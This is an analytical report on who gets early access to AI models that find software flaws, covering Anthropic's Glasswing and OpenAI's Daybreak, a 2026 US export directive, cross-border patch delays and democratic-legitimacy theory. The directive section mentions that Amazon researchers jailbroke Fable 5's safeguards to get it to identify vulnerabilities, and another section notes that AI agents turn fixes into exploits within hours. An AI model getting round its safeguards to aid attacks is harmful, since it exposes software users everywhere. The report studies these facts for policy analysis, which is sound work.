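# People abroad and the legitimacy of choosing who gets AI tools that find software flaws

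## How selected defenders got early access to AI that finds software flaws

In 2026 AI models became able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software about as well as the best human specialists, and much faster. Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, withheld the full ability of their strongest models from the general public and gave it first to defenders they had picked, sometimes at the order or request of the US government. Software and attacks on it cross borders, so a bank customer in Lagos or a hospital patient in Lyon may depend on whether the maintainer of some program was among those picked. Neither had any say in choosing the company or the government that did the picking. Whether such a choice can be legitimate towards these people, and what would make it so, is a question of both political philosophy and security policy.

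In this report, early access means use of a model's full ability to find flaws before that ability is generally available. The allocator is the company or government that decides who gets early access, and a recipient is an organisation that receives it. An outsider is anyone affected by the allocation who is not a citizen of the state whose laws and elections bind the allocator.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

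A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code or sequence of inputs that uses it. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its access programme, describes several vulnerabilities that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found. One had been for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for security and runs many firewalls. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also chained together several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine.

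A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. It protects users only once they install it, which can take a long time on hospital equipment or in a power station. The delay can be dangerous because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to work out what the patch fixed. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no patch exists for it.

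People who find vulnerabilities usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they tell the maintainer privately and withhold the details until a patch is ready. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI used its model GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's researchers checked the finding and reported it to Google, which fixed the flaw. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it knew of many unpatched flaws, so it published cryptographic hashes of the details, which are short fingerprints computed from the text. The hashes allow Anthropic to prove later that it knew the details in April, without revealing them to attackers in the meantime.

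Attackers and defenders start by finding flaws in the same way. A person or a model reads the code, guesses where the programmer's assumptions fail, and tests the guess by giving the program an input designed to break them. A defender often has to write a working exploit too, because a maintainer with hundreds of reports to read needs to know which are real, and because running the exploit against the repaired program is the most direct test of a patch. Their work diverges only when the defender reports the flaw to the maintainer and the attacker looks for machines that still run the old version. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from someone about to repair the code or from someone about to break into a system that runs it.

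An AI company that wants to help only defenders can therefore do little by looking at requests alone. It can block nearly everything that resembles security work, but then it also refuses a good deal of honest work. It can provide finished results, such as a suggested patch, without letting customers instruct the model directly. Or it can find out who its customers are and lift the blocks for those it trusts, which means choosing who gets access.

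### The right to decide

According to the all-affected-interests principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. For software that runs in nearly every country, the principle would give a say to a very large number of people whom no allocator has consulted. People could have a say without getting access themselves. A patient in Lyon, for example, has no use for a model that finds software flaws but may still have a view on which hospitals' suppliers should get one.

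"Legitimate" has several ordinary meanings, and people arguing about AI access easily switch between them. Here, a decision is legitimate if whoever made it had the right to make it, whether or not they decided well. Suppose an audit in 2030 found that no other list of recipients would have prevented more break-ins. That would be good evidence that Anthropic judged well, but it wouldn't settle whether Anthropic had the right to decide. Similarly, a stranger who invests your savings without permission has no right to do so, even if the investments do very well.

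Wide acceptance of Anthropic's power to choose who gets access does not settle whether that power is legitimate. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A firm that lobbies recognises that Anthropic has this power, but it may not believe that Anthropic should have it, and it has a motive to keep any doubts quiet. Resentment does not show that the power is illegitimate, since people often resent decisions that an official had every right to make.

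The most familiar source of a right to decide for others is a mandate, which is authority given by the people or state on whose behalf the decision is made. Governments need a mandate and normally get it from their own citizens, while companies don't normally need one to choose their customers. In 2026, governments and companies were so closely involved in choosing who got early access that it is sometimes hard to tell which of them made the decision.

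### Anthropic's list

OpenAI moved first, with a weaker model, when it opened a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. People doing security work could verify their identity and then get fewer refusals. Teams that wanted more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only scheme.

Anthropic's programme began two months later with a more capable model and a much shorter list of participants. On 7 April the company announced Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It did not plan to make the model generally available, and selected defenders would use it through Project Glasswing. The twelve launch partners, all based in the United States, were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks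 and Anthropic. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

There is a decent case that the list of partners, though heavily American, served people everywhere. Anthropic argued that the partners' systems make up a very large portion of the world's shared attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker could get in. Fixing a flaw in Linux or a major browser protects users in every country who install the update. Anthropic gave a second reason in the same announcement: the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Giving Microsoft and Apple access serves both aims, but the two may conflict when a foreign telephone company applies.

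OpenAI published its own first list nine days later. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names seventeen companies that had signed up, mostly large American banks and security firms. Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were already Glasswing launch partners, so the list widened access less than its length suggests. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the American and British government institutes that test AI systems, so that they could evaluate it.

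Anthropic's first substantial expansion abroad came on 2 June. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It chose organisations for which a compromise of their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. It worked on the expansion with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, the only government mentioned in that account.

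Anthropic did not publish the names of the organizations it added. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that they included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The trade publication SecurityWeek found that BT and Hitachi had announced their own participation. Someone in Britain or Japan could learn that a company they relied on had early access if the company said so or a journalist found out.

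### The June directive

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it. Three days later, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. An official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

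US export controls can apply inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government and the company gave different accounts of why this happened. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities. According to the administration's account in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon raised the concern and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on sale to the public could find the same vulnerabilities. It agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was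 transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts, and said this order met none of those conditions. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the government made a bad decision, but that would not show that it lacked the right to decide, at least where Americans were concerned.

The order matters to outsiders because it sorted people by citizenship, regardless of what they were defending or how they had used the model. Some recipients kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that the American security companies Dragos and Cisco kept the preview while ENISA lost its access.

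Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter. These were more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick called them "trusted partners" and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's own, so in two weeks the test for access had changed from a person's nationality to their employer. During those two weeks and for some days afterwards, a member of the US cabinet decided who could use the model.

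*US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (South China Morning Post, 2026), a Reuters report, attributed the administration's approach to fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would misuse such models. Semafor reported that American concern extended to a company in a friendly country, a Glasswing partner with links to China that was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. It also described European officials as frustrated that they now depended on decisions in Washington.

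The government lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to it. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government to extend it to the remaining Glasswing partners, domestic and international. Access for the foreign partners had depended on a legal order two weeks earlier and now depended on talks between Anthropic and officials.

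OpenAI faced a milder form of the same pressure. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied on 26 June, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". The announcement also reports that the new model was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting flaws. Anthropic's lead on that test had lasted less than three months, which suggests that early access can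 give only a short head start.

It is not entirely clear who chose the partners for GPT-5.6. Axios described them as government-approved, while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. When OpenAI released the model widely in July, after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a White House official denied that the administration had cleared anything. The official said in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies", and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that bars mandatory licensing of AI models. That statement is hard to accept fully, because the administration's request reached OpenAI less than two weeks after the administration had forced a competitor's best models off the market. If the statement is accurate, OpenAI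 alone decided who got access and the government only advised.

### From a list to an application form

Over the following months both companies replaced their lists with standing procedures. On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers of access under the name Daybreak. In the Blue tier, models refuse fewer requests for defensive work, and the Red tier adds specialised models for authorised attacks on one's own systems. Individuals can apply for Blue. Red is for approved businesses, which need further approval to use the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. When reviewing applications, OpenAI considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, and a commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

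Anthropic first widened access by letting business customers, from 21 August, have Mythos 5 scan their own code and propose patches, though they could not instruct the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that the worst risks arise when a user can steer the model directly, which a customer who receives only a patch cannot do.

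Direct access followed on 6 October, when Anthropic reopened its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. The terms are on its help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
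| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | The same for systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None |

All three tiers now include Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes as the company's most capable model for cybersecurity, available to vetted users. Many more people can apply than in April, when the Glasswing launch announcement invited applications only from maintainers of open-source software. A freelance researcher in Nairobi with a passport and a paid subscription can now at least apply. Who decides has changed much less. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a rejected applicant can reapply to Anthropic after seven days. For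 Specialized Access, the tier that Glasswing members move into, Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government. A foreign grid operator that wants the fullest access to test its own network must therefore satisfy US officials.

### Exclusion by country and ownership

Some organisations are ineligible because of where they or their owners are based. Anthropic does not sell its services in certain countries, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies controlled by owners in those countries, wherever the companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) specifies that this includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. A Singapore firm that is 60 per cent owned by a Chinese company is therefore excluded, even if all its customers are Singaporean. China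 is the only country named in the announcement. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Russia, North Korea and Iran were also among the excluded countries, and The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* applied the ownership rule to all four.

Anthropic's reason for the ban is that a government such as China's can require companies under its control to share data or help its intelligence services, and the companies would find it hard to refuse. This is a serious concern when the tool can write exploits. But the ban applies regardless of whom a company protects. It covers a hospital group in Chengdu as well as a defence contractor, and the hospital group's patients had no say in China's intelligence laws or Anthropic's terms of service.

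This ban still applies to applicants to the verification programme. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* bind every business customer to the company's policy on supported regions, so an applicant has to meet that policy before any reviewer looks at its security work. The programme's help page, as it stood on 2 December 2026, adds no further test of country or ownership. In late October the page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including the legal environment it operates in, the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel access to it, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. Anthropic has since removed the list. Reviewers may well still weigh the same factors, but an applicant in Vietnam, for example, can no longer find them on the page.

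OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China when Anthropic tightened its rule, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). OpenAI also tells applicants that Daybreak "isn't available in every region".

Neither company has hidden whose interests it favours. In explaining the ownership rule, Anthropic wrote that responsible AI companies should make sure that transformative technologies serve "US and allied strategic interests". In April it had also suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might be the ideal home for this kind of work in the medium term, which suggests that it did not see a single company as the natural decision-maker. Anthropic and OpenAI own their models and can ordinarily refuse a customer without anyone's permission. Lutnick held office under an elected president and acted to protect the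 security of the United States. These facts gave each of them some authority to decide. But their decisions also determined how soon a water company in Kenya or a hospital in France could look for flaws in its own systems, and the people who depend on those services had not bought shares in the companies or voted for the president. That leaves open the question of whom each decision-maker was authorised to act for.

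## Finding out who abroad is affected, and by how much

When a company in California gets early access, a person in Accra is affected only through software. The company may repair a program that person uses, but the repair may reach their device late, after attackers have studied it. The person may also depend on software that nobody with early access examines, and attackers may turn to it if the repaired programs are harder to break into. Early access can therefore both help and harm the same person. For example, a clinic in Accra might run Windows, which Microsoft can search for flaws with Anthropic's best models, behind a router from a Chinese manufacturer that cannot use those models.

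### Repairs that cross borders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Those fixes also reach Firefox users in countries where Anthropic sells nothing.

Excluding a firm is therefore different from excluding the people who live where the firm is based. An office worker in Chengdu whose computer runs Windows benefits from Microsoft's access. An American household with a router from Tenda, a Chinese manufacturer, gets no such benefit for that router, because Anthropic's terms bar Tenda. Finding out who loses from an exclusion requires knowing which products people use as well as which firms are excluded.

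Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, estimated how much early access changed what recipients found and disclosed. He used the public records of software vulnerabilities, which usually name the affected company and often the person who found the flaw. The 13 treated firms were the twelve Glasswing launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group was 267 firms from mainland China and Hong Kong, ranging from Huawei and Lenovo to small makers of routers and cameras. Anthropic's terms barred all of them throughout, so none could gain access during the study.

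The difference-in-differences method compares how much each group's monthly disclosures changed between the six months before the launch and the six months after it. This removes lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft being far larger than Tenda, and anything that affected every firm in the same month. The result measures the effect of access only if the two groups' disclosures would have grown by the same percentage without it. Nobody can check this directly, but the groups showed no clear divergence before the recipients began using the model, and Mosk found no effect when he repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier.

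Disclosures by firms with access rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 more vulnerabilities per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. The average recipient went from publishing about 4 vulnerabilities a month that its own staff had found to publishing 32 after it got access, which is good evidence that the model caused the increase. Recipients took no longer than before to fix the flaws that others reported to them.

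The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The rise was only about 40 per cent when Mosk compared the recipients with a second group, 26 large non-Chinese firms that had no access at the launch. He had to end that comparison in May because some of those firms may have joined in June, so it leaves out the months when disclosures rose most. But the second group resembles the recipients more closely in one respect, because firms in both could use Anthropic's public models and the Chinese firms could not. When he adjusted the main comparison for this difference, the effect remained.

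There is no sign so far that the extra disclosures have led to more attacks, although attackers read them too. Relative to the Chinese firms, the share of recipients' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent. Mosk found no change in the number exploited when he compared recipients with the large non-Chinese firms. The share fell because recipients disclosed many more flaws that attackers were not using. He calls the fall "suggestive", and his counts are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

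The study has several limits as a guide to who benefits abroad. Anthropic chose the recipients for the importance of their software, not at random. Chinese firms disclose under different rules, which require them to report vulnerabilities in their products to a ministry within two days and restrict sharing the details overseas. Mosk could count only disclosed flaws. Anthropic reported that its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, while his estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month, so most of the flaws the model found in those first weeks had not yet led to a patch. He also could not observe whether users installed the patches that were released.

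### Between the patch and its installation

AI has made the delay between a patch and its installation more dangerous. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) found that publicly available AI agents could turn some public fixes to Linux into working attacks on Android phones within hours. The fixes they traced took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones. Attackers may also see a fix before users hear about the flaw. *PoCEvolve* (2026) covers 26,803 vulnerabilities with a public fix, and 97.1 per cent of them had a fix visible before the official announcement, by a median of 18 days.

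Defenders were slow even before AI agents could do this. Dumitraș (2015) found that a median of at most 14 per cent of machines had the patch when exploits appeared for the flaws studied. More recent figures are little better. In data from 10,000 organisations, Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* found that defenders fixed 88 per cent of 52 prominent flaws more slowly than attackers exploited them. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch has risen from 32 days, and that 31 per cent of data breaches began with an exploited vulnerability.

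The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is the best-known case of damage spreading across borders after a patch existed. Microsoft had released the patch in March. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, and it still hit more than 200,000 computer systems around the world and disrupted hospitals across England, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). An English patient's treatment could depend on whether the hospital had installed an American company's patch.

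Landolt and colleagues include this delay in a mathematical model of the race between attackers and defenders. In each round, an exploit causes damage of d × (1 − c), where d is the damage if nobody has the patch and c is the share of systems that have installed it. They found that defenders do better when they get a new AI model before attackers than when both sides get it at once. This supports giving some defenders early access. But the mathematical model has a single defender and a single rate of installation, so it cannot show how the benefit divides between countries that patch quickly and those that patch slowly.

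People who are slow to install patches could even end up worse off for a time. Suppose a recipient finds a flaw that no attacker knows about and publishes a fix. Users who update that day are safer, but the fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, so someone who updates six months later spends those months with a flaw that many attackers can find. If attackers would never have found it on their own, the discovery has left that person worse off. It is becoming less likely that attackers would miss such a flaw. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and an attacker with such a model may not need a patch as a guide. If that expectation is right, even slow patchers usually gain from an early fix, though much less than people who install it immediately.

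### Patching speed by country

Few direct comparisons exist of how quickly countries install patches. The longest-running evidence concerns Conficker, a worm that began to spread through Windows in November 2008, just after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In January 2009, a third of all machines still lacked the patch. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) followed infections in 62 countries for almost six years, using servers that logged infected machines as they tried to contact the attackers. After the peak, the number of infected machines fell by more than 50 per cent a year in the fastest countries and by about 23 per cent a year in slow ones, which therefore needed more than two and a half years to halve their infections.

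Asghari and colleagues traced much of the variation between countries to how developed their information technology was and how much unlicensed software people used. National centres set up to help people clean their machines had no visible effect. These figures describe how quickly people cleaned or replaced infected machines, not how quickly they install patches, but they suggest that differences between countries can last for years.

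Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for vulnerable systems, has data that measure patching more directly. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) uses its scans of more than a million organisations to measure how long they took to fix flaws on a US government list of those already exploited by attackers. Half of the detected cases disappeared within about 175 days. Germany was the fastest country in Europe and Britain was relatively slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Lags Europe on Exploited Vulnerability Remediation* gives the British figure as 225.4 days. But *Race to KEV Remediation* (Edwards and Pagnotta) describes repair times in Britain, France and the rest of Europe as similar, with Germany much faster than all of them. Germany and Britain are both rich, so wealth alone can't explain a gap between them.

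Governments can shorten some of the delay. US federal agencies have binding deadlines for fixing the flaws on that list, and Edwards found that these agencies were 63 per cent more likely to meet the deadlines than other organisations. A government in Nairobi or Paris could set deadlines for its own agencies without an American allocator's help.

It has less control over phones. *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates* analysed 567,000 update records from 98 countries and found that manufacturers released updates at notably different times in different regions. The owner must then download the update, and *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024), a paper from Google, warns that people in developing countries may leave their devices unpatched because they worry about the cost of mobile data.

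Some software rarely gets patched. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet-facing servers that run Ollama, a program for using AI models on one's own machine. For each of five security fixes, only 0.43 to 2.90 per cent of the servers with an older version upgraded during the study. Between 30 and 65 per cent could no longer be observed, and new servers kept appearing with outdated versions.

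### Counting device-days

This evidence does not establish whether patching is slower on average outside the United States, or by how much. An invented example can show how much the difference would matter. Suppose 100 million devices run the same program, and its maker releases a patch for a serious flaw. Of these, 20 million are in the allocator's home country, where the number still unpatched halves every 10 days. The other 80 million are abroad, where that number halves every 40 days.

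Several studies have found that the number of unpatched devices falls exponentially after a patch is released, according to *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022). If N devices need the patch and the half-life is h days, then N × 2^(−t/h) of them are still unpatched after t days. Adding this up over all the days after release gives the total exposure in device-days, where one device-day is one device going unpatched for one day.

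exposure = N × h / ln 2

Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

| Invented example | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 20 million | 80 million |
| Half-life | 10 days | 40 days |
| Average time unpatched | 14 days | 58 days |
| Unpatched device-days | 289 million | 4,617 million |
| Share of all device-days | 6% | 94% |
| Still unpatched after 30 days | 2.5 million | 48 million |

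People abroad have 80 per cent of the devices but about 94 per cent of the exposure. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, almost 99 per cent of the remaining exposure is abroad, because most home users have already updated. If attackers need only hours, far fewer home users will have updated in time, but the great majority of exposed devices are still abroad. An allocator who wanted to reduce total exposure would have a strong reason to help people abroad install patches faster. Cutting the half-life of unpatched devices abroad from 40 days to 30 would remove four times as many device-days of exposure as the home country has in total.

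The half-lives in the example are plausible for some users. SecurityBrief Asia's *Slow patching leaves SMB endpoints exposed for weeks* (2026) reports data from the security company Acronis, in which Microsoft patches took a median of 7.7 days to install and the slowest tenth took 38.6 days. If installation followed a single exponential curve with a half-life of 7.7 days, the slowest tenth would begin at about 26 days, so the slowest real installations take longer than the formula predicts. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* uses a much slower baseline, in which half the patches for a typical flaw are installed after about 100 days. If some devices never get the patch, as seems to be true of many Ollama servers, their exposure grows without limit and can only be counted up to a fixed date.

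Device-days measure the opportunity for attack, not the harm, so a hospital scanner and a spare laptop count equally. Without the patch, all 100 million devices would have stayed open to anyone who found the flaw, so the 94 per cent figure does not mean that the patch hurt people abroad.

### Software that no recipient examines

People who depend on software from outside the programme may get no repairs, whether or not that counts as affecting them. People with cheap phones are an example. *Security Evaluation of Android apps in budget African Mobile Devices* (2025) examined 1,544 apps pre-installed on seven low-cost Tecno, Infinix and itel models. About 16 per cent of the apps exposed sensitive components to other apps without adequate protection, and 9 per cent leaked identifiers or location data. The paper recommends independent audits of such software.

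All three brands belong to Transsion. Anthropic's terms exclude Transsion because it is based in Shenzhen, although most of its customers live outside China. A woman in Kano who owns one of these phones still benefits from Google's access, because Google develops Android, but not when the flaw is in an app that Transsion added.

Other people may look at the neglected software instead. Outside researchers find many vulnerabilities by searching companies' products, and often earn a fee for each valid report. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers who had no link to the recipients. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on recipients' code reported 57 per cent fewer vulnerabilities in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Reports on Chinese products rose too, though that estimate is based on few people. The researchers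 remained as active as before, and seem to have moved to code where they did not have to compete with a company's staff using Mythos Preview.

This benefits people whose suppliers were left out, though probably only modestly. Part of the drop in reports on recipients' code may continue a trend that began before the launch. Even the 981 researchers who had worked mostly on that code each submitted only about one fewer report every two years. They also had no access to Mythos Preview, and they have reason to work on software from companies that pay for reports. A tax program that only Bolivian businesses use is unlikely to attract many of them.

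### Attackers who turn elsewhere

Attackers can also change targets. A criminal who wants money usually doesn't need to break into one particular company. If Microsoft and Cisco remove the flaws he would have used, he can look for easier ones in products whose makers have no access to the tools. Early access would then leave some outsiders worse off than if nobody had received it.

There is no good evidence yet that attackers have moved from recipients' products to other people's. If they had, the number of exploited vulnerabilities in recipients' products should fall, and Mosk found no change. But his data also show why a shift would be hard to see so soon. The first evidence that a flaw had been exploited typically appeared on the day the flaw was published for recipients' products, but a median of 175 days later for Chinese products. The US government's list of exploited flaws included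 72 per cent of those in recipients' products and only 6 per cent of those in Chinese ones. If attackers turned to Chinese routers in April 2026, much of the evidence might not have appeared before October. To know whether its choices are pushing attacks onto other people, an allocator would need records that cover those people's products as closely as the recipients' products.

### Anthropic's estimate of 100 million people

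In its one public estimate of how many people are at stake, Anthropic said an attack on most of the recipients it added in June could affect more than 100 million. It noted in the same announcement that most of these recipients provide critical infrastructure to many countries beyond those where they are based. The estimate appears to count people wherever they live, which gives people abroad some weight in the choice.

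The announcement gives no method or breakdown by country, so nobody outside the company can check who is in the 100 million. The figure also covers only how many people an attack could reach, leaving out how badly each would suffer and how much early access would reduce the risk. In the example above, two groups that share one program have very different exposure, and a single total would not show this difference.

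A headcount also favours suppliers whose products are used all over the world. Fewer than twenty countries have 100 million inhabitants. A program that ran every hospital in Kenya could fail all of that country's patients and still affect well under 100 million people. Anthropic said only that most of the new recipients passed that figure, not that it was a minimum. Still, an allocator that ranked applicants by headcount would tend to put a widely used office program ahead of a system that one small country depends on completely.

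The estimate may be a good reason to choose these recipients, but Anthropic counted the people affected without consulting them. They had no chance to say whether they would put hospitals ahead of banks, or to point out that the clinics in their country run on software from a company not on the list.

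## Choosing a test for who has a claim to a say

Whether an allocator owes people abroad a say depends on what gives a person a claim to take part in a decision. Even an exact count of the people abroad who depend on its choice would not settle that. Philosophers have debated the basis for such claims mostly in connection with voting. They call the people entitled to take part in a collective decision the demos, and the problem of working out who belongs to it the boundary problem.

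One answer is the all-affected-interests principle. Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle*, the introduction to a 2024 essay collection, traces it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's code of law that whatever touches everyone needs everyone's approval. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its best-known modern form in 1970, when he wrote that people should have the right to participate in any government whose decisions affect them. He thought this was probably the best general principle available, but he saw that it might give people abroad a vote. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections.

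Dahl's version of the principle covers only governments, so it would apply to the Commerce Department's June directive but not to Anthropic's choice of early-access partners in April. Most contributors to the 2024 collection extend the principle to companies, charities and other organisations. Some writers take "a say" to mean a vote, while others would accept a chance to speak, or a requirement that the decision-maker study the effects on people.

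They also disagree about how much the principle can do. Its most modest use is as a warning that something may be wrong when a decision badly hurts people who had no influence over it, though the real problem may turn out to be a violation of their rights. Its most ambitious use is to explain why democracy is justified at all.

### Goodin's argument for including nearly everyone

Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, defends an ambitious test, that the demos should include everyone whose interests are at stake. He argues that a demos cannot vote itself into being, because somebody must first decide who may take part in that vote, and holding another vote to settle that only raises the same question again. Membership must therefore rest on a principle that doesn't come from a vote. Goodin finds this one in the reasons for making decisions democratically.

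It is hard to say whose interests those are. If they are the interests that the group's decision actually affects, the definition is circular, because membership depends on what the group decides, and what the group decides depends on who its members are.

An allocator would face this circle as soon as it had more than one possible list of recipients. Suppose it has three. The vendor list has large US software companies. The national list has one response team per country, meaning the office that helps organisations there deal with cyberattacks. The popularity list has the maintainers whose software has the most users.

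Three hypothetical people abroad each depend on a single program. A bank clerk in Lagos uses Windows. An accountant in La Paz uses a tax program that nobody outside Bolivia uses. A woman in Kano uses a pre-installed phone app from a Chinese manufacturer, and the app has enough users to put its maker on the popularity list. We assume that each national team examines only software specific to its own country. The table shows whether a recipient would examine each person's program.

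| | Vendor list | National list | Popularity list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk in Lagos | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accountant in La Paz | No | Yes | No |
| Phone owner in Kano | No | No | Yes |

If only the people whom a list actually affects may vote on it, every list wins. The clerk approves the vendor list, the accountant approves the national list, and the clerk and the phone owner approve the popularity list. The rule cannot help the allocator choose, because only a list's supporters may vote on it. It also lets the allocator determine who votes by choosing the list. If the allocator adopts the vendor list, nothing changes for the accountant or the phone owner, so neither has standing to object, although each has missed a repair that another list would have brought her.

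In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique of the principle, Lagerspetz (2015) gives a simpler version in which a group chooses between two options. One would change only A's situation, and the other only B's. He thinks it plausible that both A and B had interests at stake, whichever option the group takes.

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, distinguish interests that a decision actually, probably or possibly affects. Counting probable effects has a similar fault, though it looks like a sensible compromise. If everyone expects the allocator to adopt the vendor list, the accountant does not count as probably affected. She loses her say because nobody was likely to consider her, which is what she would want to complain about.

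Goodin therefore counts everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, on any question that might come up for decision. This includes the accountant and the phone owner, but also almost everybody else. Money or time that a group spends on one thing could have gone to something else, so nearly everyone has a possible interest in nearly every decision. Goodin accepts this, and concludes in a passage Lagerspetz quotes that ideally almost every person on earth would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it was made.

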